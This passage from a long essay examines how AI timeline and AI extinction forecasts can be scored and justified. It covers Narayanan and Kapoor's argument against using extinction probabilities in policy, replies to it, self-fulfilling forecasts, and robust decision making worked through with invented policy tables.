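Waiting is even less informative when the probabilities are small. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating risks to humanity and trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by only 1.03 to 1.

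The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who report these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't settle the matter either. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always states the true probability, and G does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of F outscoring G. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

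These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. That makes the two much harder to compare, because most of the difference between their scores then comes from which of them happened to get the easier or luckier questions. If they answer the same questions, as everybody can in a tournament, they get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and the luck on those questions cancels out.

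The effect on the calculation is large. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, F's expected advantage in log score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The number of questions needed is roughly

N = 2.7 × variance ÷ advantage²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence on one side. When F and G answer different questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is about 0.5, which gives about two billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is an order of magnitude that leaves out the constants.) When they answer the same questions, the variance is also about ε²/4, so N is 2.7 ÷ 0.000025, or about 110,000.

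The organisers can reduce N further by asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%, since other events don't help detect this fault. The advantage and the variance are then both about ε/4, or 0.0025, and N falls to about 1,100.

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Shared, with probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
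| Shared, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The figures for shared questions should be about a quarter higher, because the formula assumes a bell curve but the result depends on the few unlikely events that happen.

G's error is also mild. She gives 1% to events that have an average probability of 0.5%, so she is out by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about people who overestimate risks by orders of magnitude, which is easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but by the forecaster's figures the chance of that was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rival who gave the events negligible probabilities would have put it near 100%, so the result favours the rival by about 20 to 1.

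So the claim is wrong as a general statement about scoring. With a few hundred well-chosen questions, a tournament could catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks, though it would need about a thousand if the exaggeration is slight. That is still a lot in practice, since the Good Judgment Project's data on rounding covered 380 questions in all, and few tournaments ask many questions about events that almost certainly won't happen. The questions also have to cover independent events, and 300 questions about the same financial crisis would not.

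The other part of the argument still holds. Someone who is accurate about rare floods and coups, over any number of questions, may still be wrong about extinction from AI, because the two call for different knowledge. But the argument is about small probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes, and most AI timelines give probabilities well above 1% for the next few years. Overestimates of those probabilities can be detected much sooner if there are enough separate events to check.

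### Nearer milestones and other forecasters

Asking about milestones on the way to AGI can provide more events for judging forecasts. Two forecasters who disagree about AGI in 2035 may also disagree about AI progress next year. The length of tasks that AI can complete will grow about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, but less than fourfold if it doubles every 196 days. A year of measurements should distinguish those two views far better than a year without AGI would, as long as the tests can still measure such long tasks.

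Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind but give an example of what can go wrong. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think the definition is too weak for the forecast to matter to policy. A forecaster's good record on exam questions is only partial evidence that she knows when AI will be able to replace workers, because she can predict every benchmark result correctly and still misjudge what the results mean.

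Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, so it can be used without waiting for the event. If careful thought brings people closer to the truth, and they have no easier way to guess what others will say, each does best by working out her own honest estimate. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for its long-range questions.

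Both conditions are doubtful for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is so little evidence that effort won't bring people closer to the truth. Forecasters can also more easily guess what others will say now that the tournament has published its medians. If everyone expects the others to stay near 3%, then a forecast of 3% wins whether the real risk is 30% or 0.03%. Reciprocal scoring can encourage people to take a question seriously, but it can't show which of two groups is right when each predicts its own members well. The same limit applies when the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel how many of its members will judge AI progress "rapid" in 2030. The institute will be able to score the answers that year, but the scores will only measure how well the experts predicted the panel.

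### Why ranges are hard to score

People who hold imprecise probabilities have a further problem, because no ordinary proper scoring rule exists for ranges of probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved this in 2012.

Suppose a forecaster reports "20 to 60%", and the organisers score the range by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends, where lower is better. If the event happens, she gets (0.64 + 0.16)/2, or 0.40. If it doesn't, she gets (0.04 + 0.36)/2, or 0.20. If she had said 40%, she would have got 0.36 or 0.16. She does better with the single number either way, so she has no reason to report the range she believes.

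Changing the scoring formula doesn't help. Any score for a yes-or-no event consists of two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If the rule is continuous and rewards people who hold a single probability for reporting it honestly, then for any range there is a single number whose penalties are each no larger than the range's. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore never needs to report a range.

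One can still check ranges in bulk. If a forecaster says "20 to 40%" about 500 separate events, between 100 and 200 of them should happen, allowing for chance. This is a form of calibration and has the same weakness, since a forecaster who always says "0 to 100%" will pass. Organisers could also fix a decision rule in advance, such as acting on the highest probability in the range, and compare how well the resulting decisions turn out. That tests the range and the rule together, so a range that does well under a cautious rule may do badly under another.

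Asking for a single number also affects what people report. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a proper score encourages someone with a wide range of beliefs to report its mean, even when the median might better express what she thinks. For example, if she thinks the right probability could be anything from one in a million to one in ten, with each factor of ten equally likely, her median is about 0.03% and her mean is 0.9%. The mean is the correct figure for the cost-loss rule, but a reader who sees "about 1%" should know that most of it comes from the top of the range.

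### The short record of AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI forecasters have too few resolved forecasts to check their calibration. Among the forecasts that have come due, even a single result depends heavily on judgement.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the team estimated three months later. That forecast gets a log score of −3.2 or worse, while a forecaster who had said 20% would have scored −1.6. To make up the difference, the model would need about 12 later forecasts in which it gave 80% to what happened and the other forecaster gave 70%.

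But METR's measurement was uncertain enough that the forecast may have been right. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much AI has sped up its research, whereas a seismologist can look up whether an earthquake reached magnitude 4.

*AI 2027* is harder still to score. The probability of any scenario that detailed is close to zero, so even an excellent one would do very badly on a strict log score. A fairer method is to compare the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. The team made this kind of comparison in November and found that AI research was ahead of the story. But the team was assessing its own forecast, and a scenario can be right about the speed of research for a while and still be wrong about everything that comes later.

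The miss in August was at least clear, because the team had published a number before the result came in. Sarma and colleagues want bodies independent of the AI companies to test influential models regularly against what happens. CSEP shows how that could work. A timeline model is also a computer program, so its developers could give the code to an outside group, which could run it every quarter on new data and score its forecasts for the next year. Each run would produce only a few results, many of them related, so the record would grow slowly. But the developers could no longer change the model after seeing the outcome, and the group would score rival models on the same questions.

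## The argument that such probabilities should not guide policy

Even if outside groups began testing timeline models tomorrow, they would need years to build a useful record, and governments have to make many decisions before then. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials should leave estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction out of their decisions altogether.

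1. A government that restricts people's freedom or imposes large costs on them must be able to justify doing so.
2. If the justification relies on a probability, the government must be able to justify the probability too. It can do so in three ways: by how often similar events happened in the past, by a theory that has passed tests, or by the forecaster's record.
3. Nobody can justify an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in any of these ways.
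4. Governments should therefore not use such estimates to make policy.

### The case for each premise

The first premise applies the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government wants to ban open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. It has to explain to the people who would lose the benefits of those models why a speculative future risk justifies the ban. Quoting a forecaster's probability doesn't help unless the forecaster can explain it.

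Forecasters usually explain a probability by citing past frequencies. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI, or to lose control of it.

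Even a large reference class may not help much. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls follow a regular statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't take this figure seriously, because an attack that killed everyone would be about ten million times as deadly as the worst in the data. If the curve bends slightly somewhere in that gap, the probability could be less than a thousandth of the estimate.

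Scientists can extend a similar curve for asteroids because they understand the physics. Thousands of observed small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, and data from nuclear tests help scientists calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No such theory exists for AI, so people often multiply guesses about several steps instead. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gave probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15% for five things that would all have to happen before an AI takeover. Their product is about 1%, but raising only the last three to 40%, 70% and 40% would give 7%. The method also fails when the steps affect each other. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each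 of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as unrelated.

The remaining reason to trust such a probability would be the forecaster's record. If someone who had always been right about elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that no record could reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. This claim is too strong, but a good record of forecasting rare floods would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

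With so little to go on, estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters. The wording of the question can matter even more. In a survey quoted by titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it asked people from the same sample to fill in "1 in X", after giving them examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 600,000 times the second, so whatever the true probability is, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of nearly 800.

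Such numbers still influence public debate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this "not unreasonable" on television. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that hardly anyone asked where the claims came from, because people assumed that the technology's builders must know best. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who claim no special expertise in AI, recommends examining specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe instead of debating one overall figure.

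### What the authors exempt, and what they have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they accept that better evidence could one day make these estimates usable. They also don't object to academic forecasts or to companies using forecasts privately. They support forecasting milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, and they ask for less justification when the policy is less drastic, such as preparing for economic disruption. But they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined answers.

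*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, extended the argument. It argued that even a reliable probability of catastrophe would not be enough to guide policy, because nobody knows whether some policies would reduce the risk or increase it. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defence.

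The essay also distinguishes two kinds of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects choices that nobody has made yet, so more research is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the risk of AI turning catastrophically against its makers in the same category as the asteroid. Research could show that the risk is zero.

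This is a good reason to fund the research, but not to ignore the risk in the meantime. A 2% chance justifies the same precautions today whether it comes from poor measurements or from choices not yet made, but its source affects how useful it is to wait. Astronomers could wait because they had seven years and expected better measurements soon. Whether AI researchers have that long depends on the timeline.

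In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, the two authors set out when governments need an especially strong justification for intervening. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, and regard US limits on exporting AI chips as a modest intervention. But they point out that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would gain only a few months unless governments also restricted open models, and perhaps research. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

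*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, AI as Normal Technology's latest essay, from autumn 2026, approves of weighing probabilities against costs for pandemics but still rejects it for extinction from AI. It cites a 2019 report that warned that a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. World output was then about $11,000 per person, so the economic loss would be roughly $550 per person. At $2 a year, preparation would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every 275 years, even without counting the lives saved. The case for preparing is therefore strong even though nobody knows the exact probability.

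### Replies to the argument

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that governments should leave AI alone either. Yet the 2024 essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and says they would probably make extinction more likely. That is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, and no past frequencies, tested theory or track record support it.

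Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof is unequal. People who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates, so the essay examines only reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. This is a fair answer to someone who demands a ban based on a guess. It is less convincing as a general rule, because people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk, and the state owes them a justification too. Governments also routinely act on contested beliefs, for example about inflation or the intentions of other countries. A measure that a parliament has debated openly and can repeal may be legitimate even though many reasonable people reject the forecast behind it.

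Another reader argued that governments can't avoid probabilities, because any choice about which risks to prepare for implies a view of how likely they are. Under the cost-loss rule, a government that refuses to spend £10 million to prevent a £1 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies avoid the problem as long as they are sufficient, but a government needs some view of the probability to tell whether they are.

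Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, gave the fullest defence of these probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts when they call a risk negligible, and that their readers can't tell what they mean by it. She also argued that people can usefully forecast events without a clear reference class, such as the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same period, one magazine reported that an attack was unlikely, President Biden called it a "distinct possibility" and a broadcaster published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The probabilities were easier to compare and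 got steadily closer to the truth. But Hickman picked this single success afterwards, and the forecasters could watch troop movements and were predicting an event only weeks away.

In her other example, which is invented, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone black out the US power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. If that happened, the first would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, and the second would raise theirs to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows how surprised each person was. But the first person's figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of a blackout, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it, makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. The error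 partly supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout, although consistent numbers can still be wrong.

Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an AI optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Hickman thinks the exact probabilities matter less than the events forecasters identify as warnings of a catastrophe.

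The argument succeeds against using an extinction estimate as the main reason for a severe restriction, because the figure changes 600,000-fold with the wording of the question. But it doesn't follow that such estimates should have no influence. If most of the people who study a technology think it has some chance of killing everyone, a government has a reason to investigate, even if it ignores their numbers.

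### Does the argument apply to AI timelines?

AI timelines are easier to justify than extinction estimates, though not in every respect. The first premise is about the policy, not the forecast. A government can use the same timeline to defend a standby unemployment scheme, which restricts almost nobody, or a halt to AI development, which restricts many people. The halt requires much stronger evidence.

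Forecasters have no past cases of AGI to count, but they can extrapolate trends. Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific predicted dates as weak ones. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI. Past predictions about AI also provide a reference class, but an analysis of 95 of them found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had failed.

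No tested theory connects the trends to AGI. Ord said that the trend in METR's task lengths could continue perfectly and still not give a date. But people can check more of the steps toward AGI than of the steps toward extinction. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with three *AI 2027* authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to reach the top of existing tests by 2028 but to go on failing at some routine real tasks until at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrived first. Anyone will be able to check this within a few years. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the two camps may soon agree on less.

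Timelines also vary less with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, changing the format of the answer doubled the median wait, and asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadrupled it. At a constant hazard rate, doubling the wait about halves the chance for any one year. These discrepancies are serious, but a precaution that is worthwhile at 1% would often still be worthwhile despite them. Only a precaution that cost almost nothing could be worthwhile at both 2% and 1 in 30 million.

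The same difficulty arises when a government moves from forecasting AI's arrival to forecasting the harm it wants to prevent. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029. If such AI had a 5% to 50% chance of causing mass unemployment, the probability to compare with the action threshold would be between 1.4% and 14%. Economists can at least study how earlier machines affected jobs. But the chance that such AI would cause extinction is the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so most of their objection would remain even if the timeline were known exactly.

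### How far the three fields resemble each other

Seismologists and intelligence analysts can justify many of their probabilities in ways that AI forecasters can't yet. The table compares the three fields on the conditions that allow such justification.

| | Earthquakes | International relations | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Many thousands of small earthquakes, but few great ones on any one fault | Many wars and crises, but no nuclear war between great powers | Many test results, but no arrival of AGI |
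| Stable causes | Plates move steadily for many thousands of years | Leaders, weapons and alliances change within years or decades | Methods and spending change within months or years |
| Tested models | Outsiders have run unchanged models for a decade | Tournaments test people, and researchers have begun to test models | Models are a few years old, with no regular independent tests |
| Speed of feedback | Days for small earthquakes, centuries for great ones | Usually weeks to a year | Months for test results, none on AGI until it arrives |
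| Does the forecast change the event? | No, though it can change the damage | Sometimes | Probably, in either direction |

The most favourable entries for earthquakes and wars describe small or common events. For a great Nankai earthquake, seismologists have six dates, three measurements of uplift and two models they can't choose between, so they are not much better off than AI forecasters. They do know that the fault has slipped before and will slip again, whereas nobody can be sure that the present approach to AI will lead to AGI.

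The last row is the clearest difference. A fault doesn't respond to a published probability, but companies, investors and governments do.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as their example. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat this observation as a schedule, and the forecast held for decades partly because people worked to meet it. In 1994 the companies' US trade association used it as the baseline for a plan that helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

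Forecasts of AGI could likewise affect when it arrives. If investors believe that AGI is near, they put money into the companies trying to build it, which may bring it nearer. If a company expects its rivals to keep up with METR's trend, it may try harder to do the same, making the trend a target. But a forecast of a short timeline may also persuade a government to slow development down. Evidence can have side effects too, which was part of Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's findings.

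Forecasts that influence policy are harder to score. Suppose a government reads that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, limits the supply of computing power, and sees no AGI by 2030. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right about what would have happened without the limits. Analysts who warn of an attack face the same problem when their government sends troops and no attack comes. The AI Futures Project tries to deal with this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI by much. If somebody does, its forecasts no longer apply and nobody can score them.

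A forecaster may be unable to publish a correct number. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident within ten years, and a licensing scheme would reduce it to 20%. The government has promised to introduce the scheme if, and only if, the official forecast is above 30%. No forecast can then be correct, because any figure above 30% lowers the chance to 20%, and any figure of 30% or less leaves it at 40%.

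She can avoid this by publishing two probabilities, 40% without the scheme and 20% with it. Both can be right, and the government needs both to apply the cost-loss rule. The scheme would lower the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 20% of the loss an accident would cause. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because a single probability doesn't show whether a policy would change it.

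A reader who commented on the 2024 essay also argued that "no action" has a clear meaning for an asteroid but not for AI, because companies already try to make their products do what people want, and nobody can say how much of that work counts as taking action against the risk. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. It seems better to conclude only that forecasters should compare specific policies, such as present law with and without licensing, instead of estimating the risk in a world where nobody does anything about safety.

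### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lessons about giving advice apply best to AI, because they don't depend on how earthquakes or wars work. The L'Aquila commission recommended that earthquake forecasters state probabilities and leave the decisions to officials. If AI forecasters did the same, it would also partly answer the objection about legitimacy, since the public could see which part of a decision came from a forecast and which part politicians had chosen and must defend. The intelligence agencies' experience with undefined phrases applies just as directly, since people who say that AGI is "a serious possibility" may disagree about its probability without noticing.

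Outside groups can test AI timeline models as seismologists test earthquake models, but the tests will mostly show how well the models predict the next year's benchmark results. In seismology, the Gutenberg–Richter law connects the small earthquakes in the tests to the large ones that people fear. No comparable law connects benchmark results to AGI, so a timeline model could predict those results correctly for years and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

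The success rates of other forecasters don't apply to forecasts of AI timelines. Superforecasters earned their scores on questions that mostly closed within months and for which useful evidence was available. Earthquake hazard maps are useful because faults will behave in the next 50 years much as they did in the last few thousand, while the methods and money behind AI may change considerably within five. The failed earthquake prediction at Parkfield is more relevant, because seismologists there trusted a short, regular record. Forecasters who extrapolate from a few years of AI progress also rely on a short record, and the people whose work they are forecasting can read the forecast and respond to it.

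## Policies that work across a range of AI arrival dates

A government that can't rely on any one AI timeline can still look for policies that would do acceptably well whichever one turns out to be right. Planners call such policies robust. A robust policy is seldom the best one for any particular arrival date, because some of the money goes to preparing for other dates.

### Robust decision making

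Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best response. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as a four-step cycle.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
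2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They work out what it would cost to fix each weakness, revise the policies and run them again.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used the method on its 2005 plan. The agency had intended to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan against 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

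These high-cost failures occurred only in futures where rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency then considered checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and acting if it had. Adding these checks to the old plan cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose to add the checks and also expand recycling and water storage for dry years, which left 25 failures.

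The agency didn't have to decide how likely a drier climate was, and according to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. But the method still requires judgement. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures has a 60% chance of failure only if every future is equally likely, and analysts can make a plan look better or worse by choosing which futures to include.

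The method can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most, the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The two bodies had assumed that Congress would pay none of these losses. If it paid almost any other share, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee. An official considering an AI policy can similarly ask which arrival dates someone would have to rule out to reject it.

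### Three policies and three dates

A small invented example can show how the steps work, although AI policy has no model as well grounded as a water agency's. A government has a fixed budget for preparing for transformative AI. It could spend everything on either quick safeguards or a ten-year programme of research and new institutions, or split the money between them. The table scores each policy by how much good it does if AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050. The expected values assume probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for the three dates.

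| Policy | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguards | 80 | 30 | 10 | 39 | 90 |
| Ten-year programme | 0 | 70 | 100 | 58 | 80 |
| Split | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 40 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. If AI arrives in 2028, the ten-year programme scores 0 and quick safeguards would have scored 80, so the programme's regret is 80. The split's regret is never more than 40. A government that wants the smallest maximum regret should therefore choose the split, while one that wants the highest expected value should choose the ten-year programme.

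If the relative odds of the two later dates stay the same, the ten-year programme is best when the probability of arrival in 2028 is below 34%. The split is best from 34% to 54%, and quick safeguards are best above 54%.

Choosing by regret needs no probabilities, but adding a policy that won't be chosen can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, an immediate halt to AI development, that scores 150 if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2028 and 0 for the later dates. The split's regret in 2028 rises from 30 to 100, because the halt would have done better. The largest regrets are now 90 for quick safeguards, 100 for the split, 100 for the halt and 150 for the ten-year programme. By this rule the government should switch from the split to quick safeguards, even though neither policy has changed. Expected value doesn't have this problem, and still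 favours the ten-year programme.

The last step is to revise. The split does worst, relative to the alternatives, if AI arrives in 2050, because half the budget went to quick safeguards that turned out to be premature. So the government could start with the split and, if AI hasn't arrived by 2029, move most of the remaining money into the long programme. Suppose this version scores 50, 65 and 80. Its expected value is 65 and its largest regret is 30, so it beats all three original policies on both measures. It does better because the government can change its plan, as the five-yearly checks allowed the water agency to do.

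### Ord's case for a portfolio

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues for spreading effort across arrival dates. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, and to give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on making AI go well may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything they are working on.

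He favors reserving some effort for later arrival dates, partly because the world will have changed by then. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, different people will be in power, and unemployment caused by AI may have made voters much more willing to accept regulation. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians could be wasted, and proposals that look hopeless now might pass.

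Later arrival also leaves time for projects that grow slowly. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks, because a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He now thinks this was a mistake. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that risk.

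The 80% is probably a little high, because a book influences people for years. If its influence were spread evenly from year 5 to year 15, and the yearly risk stayed constant, the book would keep about 65% of its value. The figure also depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, a book that took effect in spring 2031 would have slightly less than an even chance of doing so before AI matches top experts. Even so, a project that keeps half its value can still be worth more than one that started out worth a third as much.

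Ord himself raises the counterargument that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so direct work does more good now. He thinks this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a book would be worth 100 if finished in time, or 80 after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, while a quick project would normally be worth 60. If the shortage of people makes work done now worth 50% more, the quick project is worth 90, which is more than the book. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both the risk of finishing too late and the greater value of work done now.

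AI developers can hedge in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, separates safety measures that a developer can apply whenever they are needed from basic research that could achieve more but may take many years. Because very capable AI may arrive before 2030, the plan calls for an "anytime" approach, in which some measures are ready to use while the slower research continues.

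### Choices that a narrower timeline would change

If robust policies exist, narrowing the forecasts may be less useful. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that most new forecasts don't matter to people with a strong plan, and that a plan any small update could upset is too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, and considers such a pause a robust plan.

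One reader agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but listed several decisions that better timeline forecasts would change. Campaigners need to know whether the present US administration will make the most important decisions about AI. Philanthropists have to choose between spending now and later. A student may be considering several years of graduate school, and a safety researcher needs to know whether the first transformative systems will resemble today's.

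These positions are compatible for most updates. In the invented example, raising the chance of arrival in 2028 from 20% to 30% doesn't change which choice has the highest expected value, but raising it from 30% to 40% does. Moving the median by a few months will rarely matter to a campaigner, but moving most of the probability past January 2029 might change whom they should talk to.

A pause is less clearly robust. Elmore thinks the risk is already too high, which would make a pause worthwhile now regardless of the forecasts. But if dangerous AI is 25 years away, a pause that begins today gives up years of benefits for little extra safety, so its downside depends on the timeline. Another reader worried that campaigning too early might make people less willing to accept a pause when it would matter most. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that people will accept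 the idea more readily after an accident if they have heard it before.

### RAND's sorting of policies

In their review, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline. The sorting relies on judgement rather than simulated futures like those the water agency used. Large language models wrote most of the review's first draft under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.

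| Policy | RAND's advice |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Invest now, whatever the timeline |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Continue steadily, whatever the timeline |
| Security and safety measures | Respond to what AI demonstrably can do, and assume the shorter plausible timelines |
| Help for displaced workers | Respond to observed job losses, but build the system in advance |
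| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Makes sense only if AI arrives early |
| Waiting to see how jobs change | Makes sense only if AI arrives late |

The advice on workers is the hardest to follow. Job losses are easy to observe, so a government might reasonably wait for them before paying out. But better unemployment insurance takes years of legislation and administrative work, so a government that waits for job losses before starting this work is implicitly relying on a long timeline. Retraining may not help if AI automates office work quickly, because comparable new jobs may not appear.

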